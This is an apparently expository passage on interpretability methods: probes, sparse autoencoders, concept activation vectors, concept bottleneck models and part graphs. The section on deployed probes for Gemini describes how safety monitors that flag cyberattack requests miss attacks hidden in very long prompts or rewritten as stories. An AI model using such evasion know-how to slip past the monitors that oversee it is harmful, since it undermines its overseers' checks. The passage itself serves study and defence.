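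A probe's usefulness depends as much on how common the concept is as on how well the probe fits. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a conversation a 0.9 probability of being positive, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one conversation in 1,000 is positive, the odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations with 100 high-stakes ones, it would flag 43 high-stakes conversations and 999 harmless ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check, but not if it cuts off the user.

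The threshold should then reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions a weight of 2, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. If we ignore the security questions, this rule flags a prompt only if its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts.

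A poorly calibrated probe can still pass doubtful cases to a slower and more accurate system. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were not most uncertain at a score of 0.5, so they sent the conversations with scores nearest the median to a language model. This made sense because half their test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes, the median falls among ordinary conversations, and they do not recommend the rule for real use.

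### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Hazenoot and colleagues fitted probes to 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled sentences and tested them all on the same 500 others. Averaged over four language models, the accuracies were:

| Topic | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Social | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Governance | 81% | 84% | 85% | 87% |

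Training the probes on ten times as many labels removed only about a third of their errors. The probes reached most of their performance with the first 100 labels, and performance differed more between topics than it improved with the extra labels.

The governance figures are less impressive than they look. Most of the sentences were not about governance, so a classifier based on a list of governance words had an accuracy of 74% even though it found only 7% of the relevant sentences. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 86% when trained on most of the 2,000 sentences, almost the same as the best probe. On the other two topics, the best probes beat word counts by about 6 or 7 points.

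### Would sparse features need fewer labels?

A probe on 4,096 raw numbers can fit any labelling of 20 examples. The search for the right probe would be much narrower if the network's features were available as a list with only a few active for each input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to provide such a list. It is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a few features from a large dictionary.

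Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features, and one of them is active exactly when the concept is present. An unrelated feature that is active half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels, so about 16 wrong features would fit all ten. With 20 labels, the expected number falls to 1/64. In this ideal case, 20 examples would nearly always identify the right feature, unless a confound had its own feature.

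Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this advantage exists in practice. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had been on the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a named athlete played basketball. For each task, they passed Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token through an SAE. They then picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression on them with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They compared this probe with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard methods.

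A user would normally try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation examples. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the chosen method's AUC on new test examples. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. They repeated the comparison with 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024, and with 19 class balances from 5% to 95% positives. Adding SAE probes did not raise the average test AUC at any setting. At the smallest training sizes they often selected SAE probes, but only because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

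Validation examples would have been misleading for wrong labels and shifted test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They flipped up to half of the training labels, and the SAE probe again did worse on average. They also shifted the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and the SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression. With Llama-3.1-8B, they again found that SAE probes had no benefit for small training sets, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

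In one of the shifted tasks, a dictionary feature for mentions of living rooms picked out English texts containing "living room" almost perfectly. On French translations, its AUC dropped to 0.64 and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so the feature was narrower than the intended concept. On almost all tasks, accuracy also kept rising as the probe used more features, which suggests that few of the concepts matched a single feature.

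Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each feature's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2% to 20%, but it fell to 9% once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, through the attention rule. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues reported gains from reducing each feature to on or off and using the whole dictionary, but they compared their probes only with single-token ones. The on-off version did worse in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, though these used 128 features rather than the whole dictionary, so the disagreement is not fully settled. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight improvement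 over time, too small to distinguish from chance.

SAE features remain convenient for spotting confounds, because many come with a description. When the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, the best feature responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe can reveal the same confound with more work. When the researchers ran theirs over millions of tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

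### Probes in deployed systems

Companies use probes to monitor language models because the model has already computed the activations that probes use. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a second pass through Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion. Kramár and colleagues' results informed the probes Google has deployed in the public versions of Gemini. In their own tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, inputs unlike the training examples were the hardest to handle.

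They trained most of their probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request among files of harmless code. Averaging the token scores then fails because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as for harmless code alone. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

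Kramár and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. The table's last column covers attacks that another Gemini model rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
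| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe with a running average missed few attacks of any kind, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security as attacks. The researchers selected the windowed attention probe for further work. It was trained only on short prompts, yet its overall weighted error was 2.6%, close to the 2.4% of an attention probe that was also trained on long prompts and cost 22 times as much to train. The probe's design affected the error far more than its random starting point did. Picking the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while going from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%.

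The selected probe still missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and the researchers say their methods do little against an attacker who adapts to them. Sending the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside collections, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The average AUC was above 0.91, but on a mental-health collection the probes did worse than almost all the language models they were compared with, and the researchers could not explain why. Individual words could cause the attention probe to misclassify a message. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after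 the researchers removed the word "emergency". The phrase "responsible money laundering" could make the probe's score too low, as could putting a request for help with harassing people after a request for a holiday itinerary.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used can fix some of this. Further training on as few as 32 examples from the test datasets improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, a probe first trained on the generated messages did better than one trained only on the real examples.

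## Checking what a model's decisions depend on: concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues fit a concept activation vector (CAV) like a probe, but use it to test whether the network relies on the concept. They calculate how the network's output for a class would change if the activation moved slightly along the fitted direction.

### From a direction to a score

Let a be an input's activation at the chosen layer, v the CAV scaled to length 1, and h(a) the number that the later layers compute for a class such as "zebra". The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for this input, is the directional derivative

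S = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast h changes with each entry of the activation. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive.

Suppose the activation has two entries, s for "striped" and o for "outdoors", and the later layers compute h = 4s − s² + o. The gradient is (4 − 2s, 1), so with v = (1, 0) the sensitivity is 4 − 2s. Four zebra photographs with s = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 have sensitivities of 3, 2, 1 and −2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score would be the same if the three positive sensitivities were a thousand times smaller, because it depends only on their signs. The score also describes only very small steps. For the photograph with s = 1.5, a tiny step along v raises h, but a step of 2 lowers it from 3.75 + o to 1.75 + o.

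Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negatives each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. With so many runs, the test detects very small differences. If the scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then t = 0.05 / (0.3/√500) ≈ 3.7, which is highly significant even though the average is close to 0.5.

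### Zebras, captions and eye disease

In two widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine". At one layer, "dotted" also had a high score for "zebra", but it failed the significance test. For "dumbbell", CAVs fitted to 30 pictures per concept showed that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. This matched earlier work in which a picture generated to show what a network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding one.

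Agreement with common sense is weak evidence, so they also built a test with a roughly known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how reliable the captions were from network to network. They then removed the captions, which would lower a network's accuracy only if it had relied on them instead of the object. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. For cabs, the object mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the object's importance grew as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a decision, correctly identified whether the object or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

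TCAV was also useful for checking a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At grade 1, aneurysms typical of a higher grade also had a high score, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1. A TCAV score can help identify such a correction but doesn't provide a way to make it.

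### More random negatives help only up to a point

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much a CAV varies with the choice of random negatives. When the CAV is a difference of means, the positives stay the same from run to run, so only the average of the N random negatives varies. The CAV's variance, summed over its entries, is therefore V/N, where V is the variance of a single random example. They proved that CAVs from penalised logistic regression follow the same 1/N rule as N grows, under a few mild conditions such as having random examples on every side of the positives' average. Experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text agreed with the rule.

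The sensitivity S is proportional to v, so its variance also falls as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score often does not. Suppose the network ignores stripes and computes h = 2o. With the exact direction (1, 0), every sensitivity is 0. A fitted CAV is slightly off, say (1, δ), which gives every photograph a sensitivity of about 2δ. The TCAV score is then 1 if δ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Using a hundred times as many negatives makes δ about ten times smaller, but its sign is still random, so the score still jumps between 0 and 1 from one fitted CAV to the next.

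Averaging over runs solves this problem, because the variance of the average over s independent runs falls as 1/s. If both signs are equally likely in this example, the average has a standard deviation of 0.11 after 20 runs and 0.02 after 500, and it approaches 0.5, which correctly indicates no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of negatives for a stable score. When the vector itself is needed, for instance to steer a model, they instead recommend one run with as many negatives as possible, using the difference of means, which was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time.

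None of this corrects badly chosen positives. As N grows, the CAV converges to a fixed direction that still includes any confound in the positives. Even when the positives are a fair sample, their number limits the precision. If n positives vary as much as the random examples do, a difference of means has a total variance of V/n + V/N. With 30 positives, going from 30 negatives to an unlimited number only halves the variance.

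### Stable scores for the wrong concept

A CAV is specific to one layer, and the CAV for the same concept at another layer may lead to a different conclusion. If f is the function that maps an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's, a CAV v₁ at the earlier layer and a CAV v₂ at the later layer have the same effect only if f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

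In a network Nicolson and colleagues trained on artificial shapes, "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at another, although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network but appeared irrelevant in earlier layers. Most results were more consistent than these. At least a quarter of the layers gave different results from the rest for 23% of the concept and class combinations in the shapes network and 14% in the ResNet-50. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. When the results differ, the later layers influence the output more directly.

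A CAV can also pick up a second concept that usually accompanies the first. Nicolson and colleagues trained another network on pictures in which every red object was a triangle, but not every triangle was red. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". They consider this misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. This result isn't conclusive, because a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would also have made no mistakes if every red object in the test pictures was a triangle. Testing the network on pictures of striped red squares would show whether it relies on red.

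*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a clearer case. A network's output depends only on whether an animal is white. Half the animals in the data are cats, 90% of them white, and half are dogs, 90% of them black. If "cat" and "white" each have their own entry in the activation vector, the difference of means for "cat" is (1, 0.9 − 0.1) = (1, 0.8). A network that uses only the second entry has a positive sensitivity to "cat" for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 even though species does not affect the output.

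The causal concept effect avoids this error. It is the network's average output when we make the animal a cat, minus its average output when we make it a dog, with everything else unchanged. In this example, the effect is 0. Measuring it requires pictures that differ only in the concept, which usually have to come from a simulator or an image generator. A user who already has good contrast pairs can measure the effect by comparing the network's outputs within each pair.

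A CAV can also encode position. In a convolutional network, an activation has a list of numbers for each position in the picture, and so does the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of the CAV's list at each position. When the concept appeared only on the left in the examples, the lengths on the right were close to zero. This can be useful for testing whether a network's decisions depend on where a concept appears. For example, a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left was sensitive to a CAV for "stripes on the left", but often not to one for "stripes on the right". If position is not part of the intended concept, randomly flipping the examples can reduce the bias.

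Their case study on skin cancer shows how vectors with the wrong meaning can produce a believable result. They trained a network to recognise melanomas, with an AUC of 0.91, and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures per feature. The CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random pictures as negatives, and 60–75% accurate with pictures in which experts had marked the feature as absent. The TCAV scores looked reassuring in both cases, because irregular features counted towards "malignant", as doctors would expect, and the scores for many features were consistent across layers.

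Among the CAVs fitted against "absent" pictures, those for features with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this. Both vectors separate lesions with visible vessels from those without, so both may mostly represent "has vessels". They concluded that neither set of negatives gave meaningful scores for the medical features. A possible remedy is to fit regular structures directly against irregular ones, which gives what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV.

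### Concept regions and pattern-based vectors

Wenkmann and Garreau describe two ways to address the weaknesses of standard CAVs. In one, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) represent a concept by a region of activation space with a curved boundary, so the concept doesn't have to be linearly separable. For example, cups with handles on the left might have a value of 2 along some axis, cups with handles on the right −2, and cups without handles 0. No single cut-off on that axis separates cups with handles from cups without, but a region covering both ends does. The drawback is that computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples.

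Pahde and colleagues (2025) kept the single direction but changed how to find it. The direction that best separates the examples can differ from how the concept changes the activation. Suppose the activation's first entry measures stripes plus brightness and its second measures brightness alone. The best separating direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the brightness. But adding stripes to a picture changes its activation by (1, 0). If the network's output rises as pictures get darker, so that h is minus the second entry, the separating direction gives a positive sensitivity to stripes. The correct sensitivity is 0, because adding stripes doesn't change h.

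Pattern-based vectors instead follow the direction that correlates best with the strength of the concept. With yes-or-no labels, the covariance of each entry with the label gives the difference of means. Here that difference is (1, 0) if both classes are equally bright on average. So the covariance correction that helps a probe recognise a concept can harm a test of what the network uses. The difference of means still needs balanced examples.

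### Adding "funnier" to a film recommender

Some researchers have used CAVs to specify behaviour that a model's trainers never planned. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) started with a film recommender trained only on ratings. It represents each user and film by a list of numbers and predicts the user's rating of the film by taking the dot product of the two lists. They wanted users to be able to ask for something "funnier" or "less violent", although the recommender had never received labels for these attributes.

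They fitted the CAVs to tags that people had given to films on the MovieLens website. People who agree on which of two films is more violent may still disagree on whether to call either of them violent. The best methods therefore compared films tagged by the same person. One of these methods minimises the sum of

log(1 + exp(−v · (xᵢ − xⱼ)))

plus a penalty on large weights, over pairs in which a user gave the tag to film i and only other tags to film j. Averaged over 164 tags, the resulting vectors put 80% of new pairs in the right order. For an artificial tag that marked whether a film came out in an odd or even year, the figure was 51%, about the same as guessing. The recommender had apparently learned features that help to predict what people like, and the release year's parity is not one of them. This is a useful control for anyone who hopes to find a concept in a model trained for something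 else.

People can also use the same word with different meanings, such as "funny" for slapstick or for satire. Göpfert and colleagues divided users into groups, fitted a CAV for each group, moved each user to the group whose CAV best fitted that user's tags, and repeated this until the groups stopped changing. For a "monsters" tag, which they made by merging the tags for zombies, ghosts and vampires, this method raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. But it also raised accuracy from 51% to 59% for the odd-year tag, which has only one meaning, so part of the gain is probably overfitting.

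The work used many labels. The MovieLens data contain 465,000 uses of tags. In a second dataset, 100 people compared films on 60 attributes, each placing up to ten films above, below or level with a reference film, giving up to 1,000 judgements per attribute. Single CAVs fitted to the MovieLens tags had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with these judgements on the 36 attributes the datasets shared. CAVs fitted to the comparisons reached 0.52 on all 60 attributes when tested on other people's comparisons.

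When a user asks for something funnier, the recommender adds a multiple of the "funny" CAV to the user's list of numbers and ranks the films again. Repeated requests improved the recommendations, but the users were simulated. In the simulation based on MovieLens, their idea of "funny" was also exactly what the CAV measured, an advantage the system would not have with real people.

### Classifiers built from named concepts

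A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses many CAVs at once. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) fitted one CAV per concept, using 50 pairs of pictures with and without the concept. They replaced each activation with its projections onto these vectors and trained a linear classifier on the projections. In addition to the labels for the final task, this took up to 17,000 concept pictures for the 170 everyday-object concepts and up to 800 for the 8 skin-lesion concepts.

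| Task and measure | Original model | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, finer categories (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB, bird species (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions from another collection (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

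The concepts-only version lost 11 and 18 points on the two object tasks and did clearly worse on the second skin collection, despite the claim in the paper's summary that performance does not drop. The hybrid version adds a second classifier that uses the whole activation to correct the first. This recovers most of the loss, but the hybrid's decisions no longer depend only on the named concepts.

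Users can change such a classifier by editing its weights, which is the kind of correction the eye doctor wanted. In one case, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Across ten such cases, the edit raised the accuracy of the concepts-only version from 66% to 75% without any new pictures. Further training on pictures like the test ones raised it to 86%. The hybrid gained only 6 points from the edit, probably because its second classifier still had information about the dog.

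In a separate study, 30 machine learning practitioners chose which concepts to remove without being told what was wrong with the training pictures. They took about 34 seconds per case and raised the average accuracy on the affected classes from 62% to 72%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60%. The concept vectors in this study came from CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into a shared space, so each concept needed only a written description rather than labelled pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the features of skin lesions.

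The gain from informed edits is better evidence than the classifier's accuracy that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random directions can also give competitive accuracy. If the activations vary along only m independent directions, readings along m or more random directions are generally enough to reconstruct them completely, so the final classifier can use all the information in the activations, whatever the readings are named. Comparing the concept vectors with an equal number of random directions therefore gives a better idea of what the concepts contribute than accuracy alone.

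Schmalwasser and colleagues trace wrong concept vectors to two main causes. The first is that labels produced by another model can contain consistent errors, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Random errors do less harm because they can cancel out. The second is that the concept pictures may look different from the pictures in the final task. To check for this, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept readings are likely to be less accurate on the final task.

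When the concepts are known in advance, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) recommends training the network on them from the start, because probes had difficulty recovering the concepts from a network trained without them. This requires many more labels. On the bird task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that such a network needed 20 times as many concept annotations to match their method.

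## Locating a part of an object from three labelled images

Zhang and colleagues' part graphs find the position of a part, such as a handle, in a new picture by combining the responses of many filters with the usual distances between those responses and the part. Neither a probe fitted to whole photographs nor a CAV gives this position.

### Why one direction is not enough

The simplest way to locate a part of an object with a direction is to take the direction's dot product with the activation vector at every position. In a convolutional network, doing this with a "head" direction gives a map of scores, and the highest score marks the most likely position of the head.

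Locating a part this way can fail for several reasons. The same filter may respond to different parts on different animals, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*. The highest reading may come from the neck instead of the head, because the two appear together in nearly every example. A head seen from the front and one seen from the side produce different activations, so a single direction can only approximate both. The map is also coarse, because the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, the image network used for the part graphs, have a grid of 14 by 14 positions, about 16 pixels apart.

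Zhang and colleagues compared their part graph with other methods, two of which come close to using a single direction. On photographs of birds, they measured the normalised error, which is the distance between the predicted and true centres of the forehead, divided by the diagonal of the bird's box. With three labelled boxes, the error was 0.31 for a linear classifier applied to many candidate patches, 0.23 for a method that selects individual filters, and 0.11 for the part graph. The linear classifier used activations from near the end of the network, which may not be the best ones for locating a part.

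### The four layers of an And-Or graph

In an And-Or graph, an Or node selects its best-scoring child and an And node combines all its children. The part graph has four layers:

| Layer | Example | Where its score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Part (Or) | A sheep's head | The best-scoring template |
| Template (And) | A black head seen from the front | All its latent patterns, and how well they agree on the head's position |
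| Latent pattern (Or) | A corner of the nose, or the neck beside the head | The best-scoring unit within a square region |
| Unit | One number in one filter's response map | The strength of the response and its distance from the usual position |

The user supplies the top two layers by drawing a box around the part in each labelled image and choosing a template for it. In the three-box experiments, each part had three templates, each based on a single labelled box. The program then searches the last nine convolutional layers for latent patterns. It found an average of 4,576 per template, and each pattern had about 136 candidate units.

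### Scoring a pattern

Let p be the position of a unit and p̄ the usual position of its pattern. The unit's score is

S = 1.5·X − ⅓·‖p − p̄‖² − 10·D.

X is the filter's normalised response, or −3 if the filter does not respond. The second term lowers the score of units far from the pattern's usual position, so a strong response at the edge of the region can score lower than a weaker one near the middle. D measures how inconsistent the unit's position is with the positions of the 15 nearest patterns in the next layer up. The program therefore places the patterns of the deepest layer first and uses them to constrain those of earlier layers. Each pattern's score is that of its highest-scoring unit within a square about 75 pixels wide, a third of the picture's width.

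A pattern's position also implies a position for the centre of the part. If the centre usually lies at an offset Δ from the pattern, a pattern at p "votes" for p + Δ. The agreement between this vote and a proposed centre c is

A = −5·min(‖p + Δ − c‖², 37²).

The penalty grows with the squared distance between the vote and the centre, but stops growing at 37 pixels.

### Choosing patterns with the help of unlabelled images

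With one labelled box per template, S and A are not enough to choose the patterns. If the labelled sheep stands beside a fence post, a filter for vertical edges responds strongly at a fixed distance from its head and gets a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term for all the images of the animal, most of which have no part labels. A candidate pattern's total score is

average of (S + A) over the template's labelled images
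+ 5 × average of (1.5·X − ⅓·‖p − p̄‖² − 0.4·‖Δ‖²) over all images,

where A uses the centre of the labelled box as c. The second line favours patterns that respond in most sheep photographs, at a steady position and close to the part. Positions are comparable between photographs because the program crops each one to the animal and resizes it. The fence post scores badly in photographs without a post, since no response counts as −3.

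The unlabelled images do not remove a confound that is present in every image. If every cup in the photographs stands on a saucer, patterns for the saucer's rim will remain. They may even help the robot locate the handle, but only on cups that have saucers.

The program scores every combination of filter and position, keeps only the best of any close neighbours, and takes the top-ranked patterns in each layer. It can score each pattern separately because the total it maximises is a sum over patterns. The number it takes from each layer depends on how quickly the scores fall with rank.

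### Finding the part in a new image

To locate the part, the program runs the network once and selects the best unit for each pattern. For each template, it finds the centre with the highest total of S and A, then chooses the template with the highest total. The predicted box always has the average size of the boxes labelled for that template.

Suppose a template for a dog's head has only two patterns, one for the nose and one for the neck. In the labelled photograph, the head's centre is 30 pixels left of the nose and 10 above it, and 40 pixels right of the neck and 50 above it. In a new photograph, the nose pattern is at (150, 90) and the neck pattern is at (74, 122), measured in pixels from the top left corner. Their votes for the head's centre are (120, 80) and (114, 72), which are 10 pixels apart. The best centre is the midpoint, (117, 76), where the total penalty is 5 × (25 + 25) =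 250, compared with 500 at either vote.

Suppose the neck pattern matches a table leg, and its vote is 100 pixels from the nose's vote. At the midpoint, both votes are 50 pixels away, so both penalties reach the cap and the total is 5 × 2 × 1,369 = 13,690. At either vote, the total is half that. The best centre is therefore at one of the two votes, but two patterns aren't enough to determine which. With thousands of patterns, the best centre is where most of the votes cluster, and the cap prevents wrong votes more than 37 pixels away from shifting it.

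### Results and the hidden cost

With three boxes, the graph correctly placed 83.2% of head centres on 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, against 46.9% for the best competing method, the Fast-RCNN detector. For front legs, it placed 71.2% correctly, against 40.6% for the best competing method, an older part detector. Accuracy on heads ranged from 96.7% for hamsters to 41.1% for lobsters. Using twelve boxes instead of three added only 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three boxes are enough to find most of the relevant units, and that a user would gain more from adding templates than from adding boxes to existing templates.

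A centre counted as correct if it fell inside the true box. A stricter test required the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to be at least half of their combined area. On this test, the graph found 40.1% of the ImageNet heads with three boxes and the detector found 31.9%. With twelve boxes the figures were 55.0% and 53.6%, so the graph's advantage almost disappeared. Extra boxes helped the graph more on this test than on the centre test, probably because an average of four boxes gives a better estimate of a head's size than a single box.

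The method also relied on labels other than the three boxes. The network had learned from 1.3 million labelled images, and the tuning for each kind of animal used boxes around the whole animal. A follow-up study, *Interactively Transferring CNN Patterns for Part Localization* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017), reports that drawing a box took 3.4 seconds on average. At that rate, three part boxes take about 10 seconds, but boxes around all 11,800 birds in one of the test collections would take about 11 hours.

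This doesn't explain the advantage over Fast-RCNN, which had the same whole-animal boxes. It matters to a user without such boxes, because the researchers report no results for a graph built on an untuned network. They also cropped the test images using the true box around each animal, so their figures exclude any errors in finding the animal.

### Removing wrong patterns by hand

People can often see that a pattern is irrelevant when there are too few examples for the program to detect this. In the follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to turn activations back into pictures. They used it to show people roughly what a template's patterns represented, with one picture for each of three groups of layers. People marked the areas that did not help to locate the part. The program removed a pattern if it lay in a marked area and its score depended more on pixels inside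 that area than outside it.

The rule for marking depended on the layer. Early layers respond to small details such as edges, so people usually removed anything outside the part. Later layers respond to larger shapes such as the animal's pose, which helps locate the head roughly, so people mainly removed patterns in the background.

This took an average of 12.3 seconds per image and reduced the normalised error for heads from 0.135 to 0.115 on the ImageNet animals and from 0.177 to 0.146 on the six animals in the Pascal collection. The error fell for all 30 ImageNet animals and for all twelve of the smaller parts tested, such as dogs' eyes and birds' beaks.

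Pruning may not be a better use of time than drawing more boxes. For birds, pruning three images takes about 37 seconds and reduced the error from 0.092 to 0.088. Drawing nine more boxes takes about 31 seconds and, in the original study, reduced the error from 0.112 to 0.076. The two studies have different starting errors, so the comparison is rough, but for birds, drawing more boxes looks like the better choice.

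### Choosing which images to label

In a third study, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, had the program choose the images. It shows the user its predicted template and box for one image, and the user gives one of five answers:

1. The prediction is correct.
2. The template is right but the position is wrong.
3. Both the template and the position are wrong.
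4. The part needs a new template.
5. The part is not in the image.

After the second, third or fourth answer, the user draws the correct box. The program then refines an existing template or adds a new one.

It selects the image whose label should improve the graph most over the whole collection. Let G be the gap between the average score of the labelled images and the score of the candidate image, and let dᵢ be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations of the candidate and image i. If every image contains the part, the expected gain is proportional to

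G × Σᵢ exp(−4dᵢ).

Suppose one cup photograph has a gap of 10 but resembles no other image. Its sum is about 1, nearly all from the image itself, so its gain is about 10. Another photograph has a gap of 4 and nine close neighbours at a distance of 0.1. Its gain is 4 × (1 + 9 × 0.67) = 28, so the program asks about the second photograph. Uncertainty sampling would probably pick the first, which could be an outlier. This formula favours common views that the graph doesn't yet cover.

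The table shows the normalised error for heads after pruning and after questions, with the tuned Fast-RCNN detector for comparison:

| Method | Part boxes | ImageNet animals | Pascal animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part graph | 3 | 0.135 | 0.177 |
| Part graph after pruning | 3 | 0.115 | 0.146 |
| Part graph with questions | 10 | 0.113 | 0.148 |
| Fast-RCNN | 30 | 0.105 | 0.161 |

Three boxes with pruning did about as well as ten boxes with questions. The clearest evidence that choosing the images helps comes from the birds, where the graph had an error of 0.063 with 10 images chosen by the program and 0.108 with 20 chosen at random.

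However, the user does more work than the number of boxes suggests. The first 10 boxes for birds took 28 questions. Reaching 20 boxes took 112 questions and lowered the error to 0.043. Most of the later answers produced no new box, but the user still had to look at each prediction. Most of the graph's growth came from new templates, which fits the earlier advice to add templates before boxes. A part had about 6 templates with 10 labels and about 16 with 30.

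### From centres to outlines

A robot often needs more than a part's centre to grip it. For example, the centre of a box around a mug's handle usually falls in the gap between the handle and the mug, so the robot also needs the handle's outline. Finding outlines is called segmentation.

In the early 2020s, researchers tried using networks that generate images to outline parts of objects. A network that draws a horse has to put the head in a suitable place, so its activations at each pixel contain information about parts. A small classifier trained on these activations can learn to outline the head from a few labelled images. Researchers applied this idea first to generators that produce an image in one pass, and then to diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it step by step.

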